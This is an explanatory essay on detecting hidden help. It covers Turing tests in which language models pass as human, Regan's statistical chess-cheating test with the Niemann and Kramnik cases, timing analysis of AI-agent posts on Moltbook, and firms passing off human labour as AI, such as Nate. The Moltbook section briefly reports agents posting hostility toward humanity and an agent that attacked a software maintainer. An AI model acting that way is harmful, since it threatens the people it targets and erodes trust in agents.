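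In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model did not need a persona written by a researcher to achieve this, which weakens the objection to the American results, although matching the length of the human's answers may have helped it. The sample was small, and on the study's scale from −1 (every verdict wrong) to 1 (every verdict right), the 95% interval is roughly −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about two-thirds of the time. The study also had no weak program like ELIZA to show what these judges could detect. The 178 verdicts that judges gave after individual questions are firmer evidence, with 66 right and 70 wrong.

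The judges' reasons explain much of the failure. In 23 exchanges they mentioned colloquial Finnish, and every time they took it as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. They knew colloquial Finnish well but were wrong about what a machine could write. Segersven and Henttonen note that in earlier studies, where people pretended to belong to another social group, language had been the most reliable way to catch them.

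Results vary with the design of the test. Segersven and Henttonen cite a 2025 test by Temtsin and colleagues that got a different result from Jones and Bergen's. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, in which everyone was both judge and respondent. It found that people and models were only sometimes hard to tell apart.

### Hidden people playing machines

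In Wizard of Oz studies, such as the experiment on moral dilemmas described earlier, a person poses as a machine, which reverses the Turing test's deception. Designers also use these studies to learn how people would treat a system that hasn't been built yet.

Such studies depend on participants not suspecting the wizard, and probably few do. Judges in a Turing test are on their guard and can ask whatever they like, but Jones and Bergen's judges still mistook a third of the real people for AI. In a Wizard of Oz study, the experimenter has usually told participants that their partner is a machine, and they are busy with some other task, so they should be even less likely to suspect a human.

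It is difficult to measure how often participants suspect a hidden human. Those who have guessed the truth may carry on as if they hadn't. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) distinguishes between being aware of an experiment's hypothesis, wanting to go along with it and having a strategy for doing so, and notes that awareness alone doesn't always change behavior. Asking participants afterwards whether they suspected a human can overstate suspicion, because the question suggests the answer. An experimenter could correct for this by giving half the participants a real machine and asking everyone the same question. If 20% of those with a hidden human and 15% of those with a machine reported suspicion, only the five-point difference would be evidence that people had noticed the human.

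### Which expertise helps

Most of these experiments used members of the public as judges, so they don't show whether experts would do better. Knowing the subject is not always enough to tell a program from a person. Shieber describes an early test of PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Paranoid patients typically give irrelevant replies, so PARRY's irrelevant replies looked like symptoms.

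In 1991, computer experts could easily spot the tricks that the Loebner programs had borrowed from ELIZA. Studies of language models have not consistently found that such knowledge helps. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, people who said they knew more about how the models worked were no better at identifying them, nor were people who used chatbots more often. According to *Inverse Turing Bench*, the three-party experiments also found no consistent link between accuracy and either kind of experience.

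Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found the opposite in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. They paid people to read 300 nonfiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. The majority vote of five people who frequently used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. These readers had no special training, and they did better than most automatic detectors, even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI's text or tried to make it sound more human. They looked for words that AI overuses, but also for excessive formality and a lack of originality.

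A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters, so five independent judges who were each right 93% of the time would together do about as well as this panel. Even 93% is far higher than any accuracy rate in the Turing tests.

The results may differ because the studies used different tasks and counted different things as experience. An article gives a reader hundreds of words in a model's polished style, while the chat experiments used short messages from models told to be casual and make mistakes. People who regularly edit a model's prose also learn its patterns, which someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may not. None of these experiments tested either explanation directly, since none gave the same judges both tasks.

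Judges' accuracy may depend as much on what they ask as on what they know about the machine. In Jones and Bergen's test, judges were right 78% of the time when they asked about logic or mathematics and 75% when they asked about human experiences, though better judges may have chosen better questions. In Finland, accuracy was somewhat better than chance on questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models, but there were only 24 such questions. Students in San Diego did slightly better than online participants in the three-party test, possibly because they could ask each other about the campus.

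Replacing human judges with AI is not yet a clear improvement. *Human or Machine?* (2026) had nine models judge spoken conversations, and several called almost everything human. The models averaged 45% accuracy and the best reached 63%, compared with 73% for human judges.

### From a rate to a single event

All these experiments measure how often something happens under set conditions. Pfungst's results show that Hans needed to see someone who knew the answer, but they don't show who gave him the signal on a particular afternoon in July. A single success without help is also not good evidence of thought. With the numbered cards, Hans was right about one time in twelve when the questioner didn't know the answer, so months of exhibitions would have given his admirers plenty of such successes to remember.

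An experiment also shows only how its subject behaves at the time of the test. Some of Hans's defenders said that he had been able to think until the experiments spoiled him. Stumpf could reply that Hans was still solving decimals and naming calendar dates for von Osten as well as ever. Nobody can make that check on Deep Blue. A company may also have replaced the version of a language model that produced a disputed message, and the same version can behave quite differently with another prompt. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with one prompt and 36% with another, so we can't apply either figure to an anonymous message whose prompt is unknown.

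The horse's success rates in Pfungst's experiments could not show whether von Osten had meant to deceive, because they would have been the same if von Osten had trained the horse to respond to secret signals. Stumpf thought such training would have made von Osten both a fraud and "a genius of first rank", and that he was probably neither. He argued that nobody had the right to accuse an old man with an unblemished reputation of such an elaborate lie when an innocent explanation fitted the facts.

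## Statistical tests for hidden help, in chess and among AI agents

Pfungst could fit Hans with blinders and ask the question again. A chess federation investigating a suspicious player usually has only the games, and people studying a network of AI agents may have only the posts. Both can still look for statistical patterns that an honest player or an unaided agent would rarely produce.

An engine on a phone can now beat any grandmaster, so the usual suspicion in chess is that players are secretly getting help from machines, the reverse of what Kasparov suspected.

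### Measuring agreement with an engine

Ken Regan, the computer scientist who at first took AlphaGo's shoulder hit for a beginner's move, has spent years developing a test for this kind of cheating. According to Oxera's *Computer move*, the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses his method. Regan explains in *Littlewood's Law* (2013) that the test checks whether a player's moves agree "too closely" with those of strong engines, and that nobody has to watch the player.

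A raw count of agreements would be misleading. Strong players agree with engines more often than weak ones do, and almost everyone agrees with them when there is only one sensible way to recapture a queen. Regan therefore estimates how likely an honest player with a given rating would be to choose each move in each position. (A rating, or Elo, is a number that chess bodies calculate from a player's results.) His slides *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* give the basic version of the model as

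p(i) = p(1) × exp(−(δ(i) / s)^c)

Here p(1) is the probability that the player chooses the engine's favorite move, p(i) is the probability of some other move i, and δ(i) is how much worse the engine rates that move. The numbers s and c describe the player. A player with a low s notices small differences between moves, and a player with a high c rarely makes big mistakes.

Suppose s is 0.1 and c is 0.5, and a position offers only three moves: the best one, one that is 0.1 worse and one that is 0.9 worse. The exponential term is 1 for the best move, 0.37 for the second and 0.05 for the third. Dividing each term by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the moves about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.

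Regan can also estimate a player's rating from their moves. In 1979 Anatoly Karpov, rated 2705, and Mikhail Tal, rated 2615, tied for first place in a tournament in Montreal. Judged by their moves, Karpov played like someone rated 2625 and Tal like someone rated 2730. But the margins of error were 155 and 185 points, so even 18 games each were too few to tell which of them had played better.

To test for cheating, Regan adds up the probabilities to get the expected number of agreements and compares it with the actual number:

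z = (actual agreements − expected agreements) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number would vary by chance. Suppose a player makes 200 moves, and the model gives an honest player of the same rating a 55% chance of agreeing with the engine on each. The expected number of agreements is 110, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 7. If the player agrees with the engine 138 times, the z-score is 28 / 7 = 4. For a stronger player with an expected rate of 62%, the same 138 agreements would give a z-score of only about 2. Roughly one honest performance in 50 would score that high.

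In his slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan estimates that a z-score of 4 or higher occurs naturally about once in 31,574 times. That figure is right only if honest players' scores follow the standard bell curve. He checks whether they do at every rating level by running millions of randomized trials on artificial "Frankenstein players".

### What a flag is worth

When a player does something honest players do only once in 31,574 times, the probability that the player cheated still depends on the base rate, or how common cheating is. If a test wrongly flags 1 honest player in 10,000 and catches half of all cheats, then applying it to 100,000 honest players and 20 cheats will flag about 10 honest players and 10 cheats. Anyone it flags is as likely to be honest as not.

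The same test means something quite different where cheating is more common or less common.

| Cheats among 100,000 honest players | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged player cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

The last column is hard to fill in for a real tournament because nobody knows the true number of cheats. Cheating is probably more common online, where players sit at home, than in a hall with arbiters and metal detectors.

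False flags also increase with the number of tests. If each of the 100,000 honest players enters 50 tournaments and investigators test every performance separately, they should expect about 500 false flags instead of 10. A fan who remembers only the strangest of those performances has in effect run all the tests and reported one. The Guardian was similarly selective when it published the best parts of eight GPT-3 articles.

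Regan's slides *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* describe three uses for his results, depending partly on the z-score. A result can give arbiters a hint during a tournament, support other evidence of cheating, or serve as evidence on its own. The last use requires a z-score above 5, or perhaps 4.75 or 4.5. An honest player would exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million performances, so a threshold of 5 would reduce the expected number of false flags in the example from 10 to about 0.03, but the test would also miss more cheats.

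With physical evidence, a lower statistical threshold can be enough. Suppose a flagged player has a 50% chance of having cheated, and an arbiter sees the player doing something that is ten times as common among cheats as among honest players, such as leaving the board before every difficult move. If the flag and the behavior are independent, the chance that the player cheated rises to 91%.

### Carlsen and Niemann

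On September 4, 2022, world champion Magnus Carlsen lost to the American teenager Hans Niemann in the third round of the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* says that Carlsen then withdrew from the tournament and made statements insinuating that Niemann had cheated.

Two days after the game, Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was 12 and again when he was 16. According to Michigan Public's *Hans Niemann is accused of cheating in more than 100 chess games* (2022), he said that only the first time was in a tournament with prize money and that he had never cheated while streaming. He strongly denied cheating in any over-the-board (face-to-face) game.

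In October 2022, Chess.com, where Niemann had played many of his online games, published a 72-page report alleging that he had "likely cheated" in more than 100 online games, including several in events with prize money, some when he was 17 and others while he was streaming. Doggers, in *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games*, reports that Chess.com called him the fastest-rising top player in modern classical chess but had found no clear evidence that he cheated in person. McGourty (2022), in *Chess.com release 72-page Hans Niemann report*, quotes the company acknowledging "a lack of concrete statistical evidence" about the game with Carlsen.

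Given Niemann's admissions, it is reasonable to suspect him more from the start than a player with no such history. The admissions are weaker evidence about St. Louis than about his online games, because someone who can cheat at home by opening another window needs an accomplice or a concealed device in a playing hall. ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros* reports that the tournament had several anti-cheating measures and that no organizer noticed anything suspicious about Niemann's behavior.

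Regan analyzed Niemann's games from the Sinquefield Cup and from 13 over-the-board tournaments in the previous three years. He found no statistical evidence of cheating in any of them, according to *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*. FIDE's decision described Niemann's results as "peaks and troughs" consistent with his expected level.

Both sides could easily overstate this finding. TIME reports that Regan largely endorsed Chess.com's report and was not exonerating Niemann. He was frustrated that Niemann's lawyers had stretched his words to suggest he disagreed with the report. Finding evidence of cheating in one set of games is consistent with finding none in another.

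Carlsen's side also made a good argument that the test can miss occasional help, because a top grandmaster may need it only once in a game, when one move wins and the rest don't. In the earlier example, a single extra agreement in 200 moves would raise the z-score by about 0.14, far too little to notice. A player who received three moves in each of nine games would gain only about 12 agreements, because the player would have found more than half of those moves anyway. That would add about 1.7 to the z-score and usually leave it well below 4. FIDE's ethics commission agreed that statistics were very unlikely to detect help with one move at this level.

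Kasparov suspected Deep Blue because of two or three moves in one game. Regan's method can't confirm or dismiss such a suspicion, since it depends on hundreds of ordinary choices and would give a brilliant move no special weight.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and others for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and an unlawful boycott. According to ChessArena's *Magnus Carlsen was found guilty and is fined with €10k*, the federal courts dismissed the suit but left some questions open for further litigation, and the parties then settled out of court. No court had ruled on whether anyone had cheated.

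In December 2023, FIDE's commission cleared Carlsen of three charges and fined him €10,000 for withdrawing. KEYT quotes the commission as calling the dispute "an in-between situation", in which a complaint can be well-founded even though the suspected person is not found guilty. FIDE's report also noted that Niemann had cheated in rated online games, which didn't match his own account. So Carlsen had reason to distrust Niemann, but this wasn't evidence that Niemann had cheated in the game Carlsen lost.

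### Kramnik's streaks

Vladimir Kramnik, another former world champion, has publicly voiced suspicions about many more players. From September 2023 he posted about alleged cheating in online chess, especially in Titled Tuesday, a weekly Chess.com event that he called "Cheating Tuesdays". FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026) describes posts in which he published statistics about named players and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. The dispute centered on Nakamura, Daniel Naroditsky and David Navara. Kramnik says he never accused anyone of cheating and was asking for investigations.

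FIDE's Fair Play Commission, which investigates cheating, found that he relied mainly on winning streaks, performance ratings and "accuracy", a score for how closely a player's moves match an engine's. An honest player who plays enough games can have long winning streaks. Someone with a 90% chance of winning each game has only a 1.5% chance of winning the next 40, but over 10,000 online games that player should have about 15 separate streaks of 40 wins or more. If the chance of winning each game is 80%, the expected number drops to about 0.3. The strength of the opponents and the total number of games therefore matter as much as the length of the streak.

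The Fair Play Commission asked several experts to examine the claims. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and academic, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and concluded that their streaks were normal. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Nakamura or Naroditsky. He and another analyst, Jeff Sonas, also defended Professor Rosenthal's earlier study of streaks, which Kramnik had criticized.

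Kramnik replied that they had misunderstood his method, which looked for "overperforming streaks", not just winning ones. He accused Regan of bias and called the other research flawed or fabricated. Measuring a streak against what a player's rating predicts would be better than counting wins, but he would also need to count all the players and periods he had searched before finding the streaks he published.

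Regan and Sonas complained that Kramnik had not disclosed his data, his methods or his team's qualifications. Kramnik says he offered his statistics for independent review and FIDE ignored him. He later refused to answer the investigators' questions, saying they had no jurisdiction. The FIDE chamber that heard the case accepted that the experts had worked from fragments and had not definitively proved his system unreliable. This helps him only a little, because nobody can refute a method without knowing what it is. Without those details, readers of his posts also could not find out how often the method would flag an honest player.

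On July 3, 2026, all three members of the chamber found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing to act as a role model. A majority also found him guilty of other offenses, including making "reckless or manifestly unfounded" accusations of cheating. The chamber acquitted him of three charges, banned him for two years with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do twelve months of unpaid service to chess.

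The chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on several charges. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that other leading players' public complaints about online cheating gave Kramnik acceptable grounds for suspicion. The majority answered that general concerns about cheating can't justify suspicion of a particular person. This answer is sound statistically as well as legally, because even if 5% of the players in an event cheat, a player we know nothing else about is 95% likely to be honest.

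The chamber also observed that operators of other detection systems do not publish results about named players, because suspicion can damage a career. It found evidence that at least one player had suffered panic attacks and withdrawn from competition. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. The Fair Play Commission said it did not mean to imply that Kramnik's posts had caused his death, and Kramnik denies any connection.

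Kramnik rejected the decision, and World Chess quotes him saying that FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns". He appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for December 4, 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). No news of a ruling had appeared by the next day. He has also said he is suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages.

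### Moltbook and the four-hour heartbeat

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened on January 28, 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some of their posts discussed whether they were conscious, announced a religion called Crustafarianism or declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Each agent had a human owner, who could tell it what to post or leave it to run on its own. The agents ran on language models, but showing that a model had written a post didn't rule out that the owner had asked for it.

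Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to distinguish posts agents made on their own from those prompted by humans. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. An owner can also prompt the agent at any time. Li reasoned that agents acting alone would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would break the pattern.

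Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 hours have an average of 4.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the coefficient is about 0.03. Gaps of 0.2, 9, 1 and 20 hours have an average of 7.55 and a standard deviation of about 7.97, so the coefficient is about 1.06. Dividing by the average lets an investigator compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts every day.

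The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Li calculated the coefficient from posts alone, for the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times.

| Coefficient of variation | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% |

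Of the agents that posted at least five times, Li classed the 15.3% below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1.0 as human-influenced. Fewer than a fifth of the agents in the data posted that many times.

### What irregular timing can mean

Li had a better reason than Poe to expect a machine to act at regular intervals, because OpenClaw wakes agents on a regular schedule. But each agent decides whether to post once it is awake.

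That decision alone can make the timing look irregular. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and, with no human involved, posts on a random quarter of those occasions. The gaps between its posts will be multiples of four hours, and over a long period their coefficient of variation will be about 0.87. Li's test would put this entirely autonomous agent in the middle group.

An interruption can have a larger effect. If an agent has 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, because the site or its owner's computer was down, its coefficient is 1.44. An investigator who didn't exclude the interruption would class the agent as human-influenced. Li acknowledges that technical problems, or an agent's varying interest in the site, could also make timing irregular.

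Regular timing is just as ambiguous. A person can write a week of posts and have a script publish one every four hours, much as the experimenters in the moral dilemma study recorded their audio clips in advance. In Li's own figures, the typical agent classed as autonomous made 11.3 posts a day, or about one every two hours. An agent that wakes on the usual four-hour schedule and posts once each time makes only six, which suggests that something other than that schedule was involved.

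Li checked whether two other signs of human influence supported the classification. The first was the content of the posts, including promotional language and phrases that suggested an agent was completing a task. The second was the profile of the Twitter account that controlled the agent. Neither had a statistically significant association with timing, and both scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

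Li takes the lack of overlap between the three signals to mean that they capture different kinds of human influence, since an owner might have an agent post advertisements on a regular schedule. That is possible, but some overlap would be likely if all three measured human influence at all well, and we would also see no overlap if timing had little to do with human influence. Li did find some groups of similar posts that fitted the theory. One consisted of 118 identical posts offering to trade "karma", the site's approval points, all from agents with very irregular timing.

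The test would be more useful if researchers knew its error rates, as Regan does for his. They could run several hundred agents, leave half alone, prompt the others at times chosen by real owners, and calculate the coefficient for each. Suppose 70% of the prompted agents and 40% of the others scored above 1.0. If half of all agents were prompted, a score above 1.0 would raise the chance that an agent had been prompted from 50% to 64%. That would be useful for studying a large population but would be weak evidence about who wrote any one post.

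### The six viral themes

Li then traced six of the themes that had made Moltbook famous, finding the first agent to post about each and comparing how common the theme was before and after the site's shutdown.

| Theme | First agent's timing | Fall after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
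| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

Li attributed the first four to human influence, the "my human" posts to Moltbook's instructions, and the secret languages to a mixture of causes. The explanation for the "my human" posts is convincing, because the instructions suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with".

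Li stresses that none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence, because Li could classify only four of the first agents, and only 15.3% of all classified agents counted as autonomous. If timing were unrelated to who started a theme, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of the four was autonomous, and about a 39% chance that at least three were irregular.

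The declines after the restart are also hard to interpret. Li sees the 2.5-fold fall in posts about consciousness as a sign that the theme depended on continued human effort. But the "my human" posts fell further, which Li attributes to a disruption to the site's automated suggestions. A theme can also fade because agents and their owners have moved on to something else. Hostile posts fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, a much larger drop than the others and the best evidence of the six. But the agent that posted the first hostile post had a coefficient of 0.88, almost exactly what the invented agent with no human involvement would score.

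Some of the argument depends on how the posts read. The first post about consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and Li considered it more consistent with careful human writing. The founding post of Crustafarianism included the line "63 Prophet seats remain", which Li took as a mark of human creativity. Language models can easily write both kinds of text. Kasparov made the same sort of judgment when he decided that no computer would leave a pawn alone.

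### The 44-hour shutdown

Because the other signals didn't match the timing, Li relied mainly on a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that affects two groups differently. A security breach forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, until February 3. The site reset every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% overall, which is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% given elsewhere in the paper, but 87.7% is well above both. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first because their owners were paying attention, while the owners of autonomous agents took longer to notice the outage.

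Elsewhere the paper gives the opposite account. From February 3 to 6, 47.9% of active agents had regular timing, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li explains that autonomous agents needed no manual reconfiguration and so resumed before human operators did. Both percentages could be correct because they cover different periods, but the two explanations contradict each other. If either result counts as confirmation, the shutdown was a weak test. Kasparov's theory that a grandmaster helped on only some moves was hard to test for the same reason.

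The first explanation fits the need for new credentials better. But if owners had to reconnect their agents themselves, the order in which the agents returned shows how closely the owners were watching. An attentive owner might write an agent's posts, or might enjoy seeing what it does when left alone.

Another problem is that the share of agents classed as autonomous varied with the period measured. It was 9.2% just before the shutdown, 47.9% just after it and 39.3% between February 7 and 10, but 15.3% over the full fourteen days. Some of the change comes from agents joining and leaving. Li found that agents that looked regular over a short period often looked irregular over a longer one, so the 15.3% figure depends partly on how long the researcher watched.

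### Coordinated accounts and an open database

Timing was more useful when Li used it to link accounts. Four accounts made 131,399 comments, about a third of those Li analyzed, nearly all on February 5. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents would hardly ever find so many of the same posts so quickly, so this is good evidence of coordination. It is weaker evidence that one person ran all four accounts. Li found that their comments were more varied than usual, which could mean that there were several operators or that the prompts were deliberately varied. Someone presumably set up the scheme, but no one could have typed that many comments in a day.

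Li summarizes several other investigations that examined Moltbook's systems or checked individual posts. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was unprotected and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the same weakness to post as any agent. Like Racknitz's replica of the Turk, this finding showed only that hidden human help was possible. It didn't identify which posts people had written.

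Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, checked some of the most widely shared screenshots. He found that several either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. For those screenshots, his evidence is much stronger than any timing statistic. The Network Contagion Research Institute analyzed about 47,000 posts from the first three days and concluded that it was "fundamentally ambiguous" which ones came from people. Li criticizes the institute for treating the difficulty of telling them apart as a conclusion, but its verdict still seems right for most individual posts.

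Ordinary activity on the site was much duller than the screenshots. Lin and colleagues found that more than 93% of comments received no reply and that about a third of all messages were copies of popular templates. In Li's data, when one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on one of the first agent's posts about 1% of the time. Anyone who judged the agents' social abilities by the most famous exchanges was relying on a selected sample, whether humans or agents had written them.

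### Prompted behavior can still be real

Owners may have prompted every one of the famous posts, but the blogger Scott Alexander has argued that prompted behavior can still be real. An owner might tell an agent to found a religion, and the agent might then write a scripture, recruit other agents and answer their objections. The agent would deserve no credit for the idea, but its writing and recruiting would still be evidence of its capability, provided that the owner didn't steer those too.

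Alexander's point matters more when the behavior is harmful, as when an agent attacked a software maintainer. If an owner asks for a manifesto against humanity, the agent's compliance shows what it will do on request, and the hostility may be entirely the owner's. The manifesto can still influence other agents that read it without knowing who asked for it. We can't tell from a coefficient of 1.06 whether the owner typed a single word, a topic or the whole text.

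## Court records and insiders on human labour sold as AI

The timing of a Moltbook post couldn't show who wrote it. A company that hides people behind its software leaves better evidence, because it has to recruit those people, pay them and tell them what to do.

Someone who bought sneakers through the shopping app Nate tapped a button and received them a few days later. The customer saw only an interface, a delay and a correct result, and a worker typing into the retailer's order form could produce all three as well as a program could. Only the delay might have revealed the worker, and few people time an order that will take days to arrive.

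Companies can sell human work through software without hiding it. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace named after the chess-playing automaton, buyers post small jobs such as transcribing audio clips. They know people will do the work, though their customers may not. Sarah O'Connor recalls in The Straits Times' *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026) that in the 2010s these workers filled the gaps in supposedly automated systems.

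### What Nate told its investors

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to build an app that would complete a purchase on any shopping website with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

According to the SEC (2025), Saniger described Nate in his first pitch to investors as "able to transact online without human intervention". He told one venture capital fund that the average order took 10 seconds. When another fund asked him in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved, he replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for the customers and websites Nate was aiming at. The SEC alleges that contractors, mostly in the Philippines, were placing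 virtually all the orders by hand. Within five weeks each fund had invested $4 million.

Nate opened the app to the public that July. In the spring of 2021 it told a second round of investors that its neural networks could understand a web page's code and shop as consumers do. The round closed that June and raised about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. On June 11, an employee who worked on automation confirmed to him in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

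Prosecutors used almost the same words in the indictment, alleging that Nate's automation rate was "effectively zero percent", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. They say Nate had some AI, which Saniger bought from another company and hired data scientists to develop, but it never became able to complete purchases consistently. Hundreds of "purchasing assistants" in a Philippine call center made the purchases instead.

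In the fall of 2021, as the holiday shopping season approached, Saniger had his engineers write bots, simple programs that can buy only from websites their makers have prepared them for. He had told investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots", and had warned in his first pitch that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product. The bots soon completed a significant share of purchases. So from late 2021 software was completing some purchases without human help, but it was much cruder than what investors thought they had paid for.

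### Why a test purchase proved nothing

An employee of one of the first funds successfully bought something through the app before the fund invested. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could quickly complete any orders those people placed later.

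A successful test purchase is therefore almost no help in judging whether people are secretly placing the orders. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that they are. If real automation would complete 95% of test purchases and a team on standby would complete 99%, by Bayes' rule a success should raise the investor's estimate only to 10.4%.

A large number of orders might not have exposed the workers either. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports that Saniger pitched a product capable of 10,000 transactions a day. If a worker needs two minutes to fill in a retailer's form, 10,000 orders take about 333 hours of work, which 42 people could do in eight-hour shifts. A burst of orders from accounts that Nate didn't recognize would have been a better test, because a call center can't add workers as quickly as a company can run more copies of a program.

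In October 2021 a deadly tropical storm struck the Philippines, orders piled up, and Nate opened a second call center in Romania. The backlog was a clue to the human labour, since the storm should not have slowed software running in a data center elsewhere. Similarly, the chess-playing Turk stopped performing in Richmond when the man inside it fell ill. But prosecutors say that Saniger had told the workers to put investors' orders first, so the investors, who had the most reason to notice the backlog, probably never saw it.

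### How the secret came out

Most of Nate's employees didn't know how much of its work was automated. Saniger allegedly told the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with colleagues, restricted access to a dashboard that showed the automation rate, and called the figures a trade secret. Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault report in *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement* that, according to the indictment, he also told contractors to remove any mention of Nate from their social media.

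In June 2022, two people with direct knowledge of Nate's practices said in The Information's *'AI' Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors* that workers in the Philippines had entered the data by hand for a significant portion of transactions in 2021, sometimes hours after the customer tapped the button. Gizmodo quotes the report as putting the manual share between 60% and 100%. The lower figure doesn't necessarily contradict the Slack message, because the bots arrived in the last months of that year.

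Saniger told investors that Nate relied on "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risks, labeling data, training and a few "edge cases", according to government filings quoted in Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. Honest AI companies employ people for all of these, so the explanation was hard to refute without knowing how many orders people completed.

Nate failed to raise a third round and shut down in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything. Prosecutors say it had raised more than $40 million and the SEC says more than $42 million, while The Information had reported more than $50 million.

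MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that the court released Saniger on a $250,000 bond and allowed him to live in Spain. Pretrial motions were due in September 2026, and the court had scheduled a status conference for November 5. No news of a verdict or plea deal had appeared by early December.

### Just Walk Out and the 700 reviews

Amazon's Just Walk Out, a harder case, uses cameras and sensors to track what customers take from shop shelves and charges them after they leave. The Information reported in May 2023 that a year earlier Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labeling video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. The 700 figure, which later became famous, came from one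 unnamed source, according to Tabla.

Few people noticed the story until April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its US grocery stores. The story then went viral, often as a claim that workers in India had been watching shoppers live. In *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, The Information, which broke the story, called its spread an example of how online media distort information.

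Amazon replied that its software produced receipts automatically, without staff watching live video, and that staff labeled data. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave more detail in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. He said staff had labeled a significant portion of the early sessions in large stores to train the software, but not while it was generating the receipts. He said staff did review a "small portion" of receipts, mainly when the software was unsure. He said 700 "sounds high" but would not give the actual percentage.

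Much of this is compatible with the original report. Amazon mainly denied the exaggerated claim that people watched shoppers live, and acknowledged that people labeled video and checked some receipts. The main disagreement is over how many sales needed checking. Kumar suggested that the figure of 700 combined different kinds of work. This is possible, but the reported target of 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales makes it less likely, because a company would more naturally set such a target if it wanted to stop checking receipts than if it was collecting examples to train a model.

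A correct count of reviews still wouldn't show how accurate the software was. Suppose staff reviewed 700 of every 1,000 sales and changed 14 receipts. If the other 300 receipts were right, the software alone would have been right on 98.6% of sales. If staff changed 350 receipts instead, it would have been wrong on more than a third of sales. Amazon could settle this by publishing how often reviewers changed a receipt before the customer got it.

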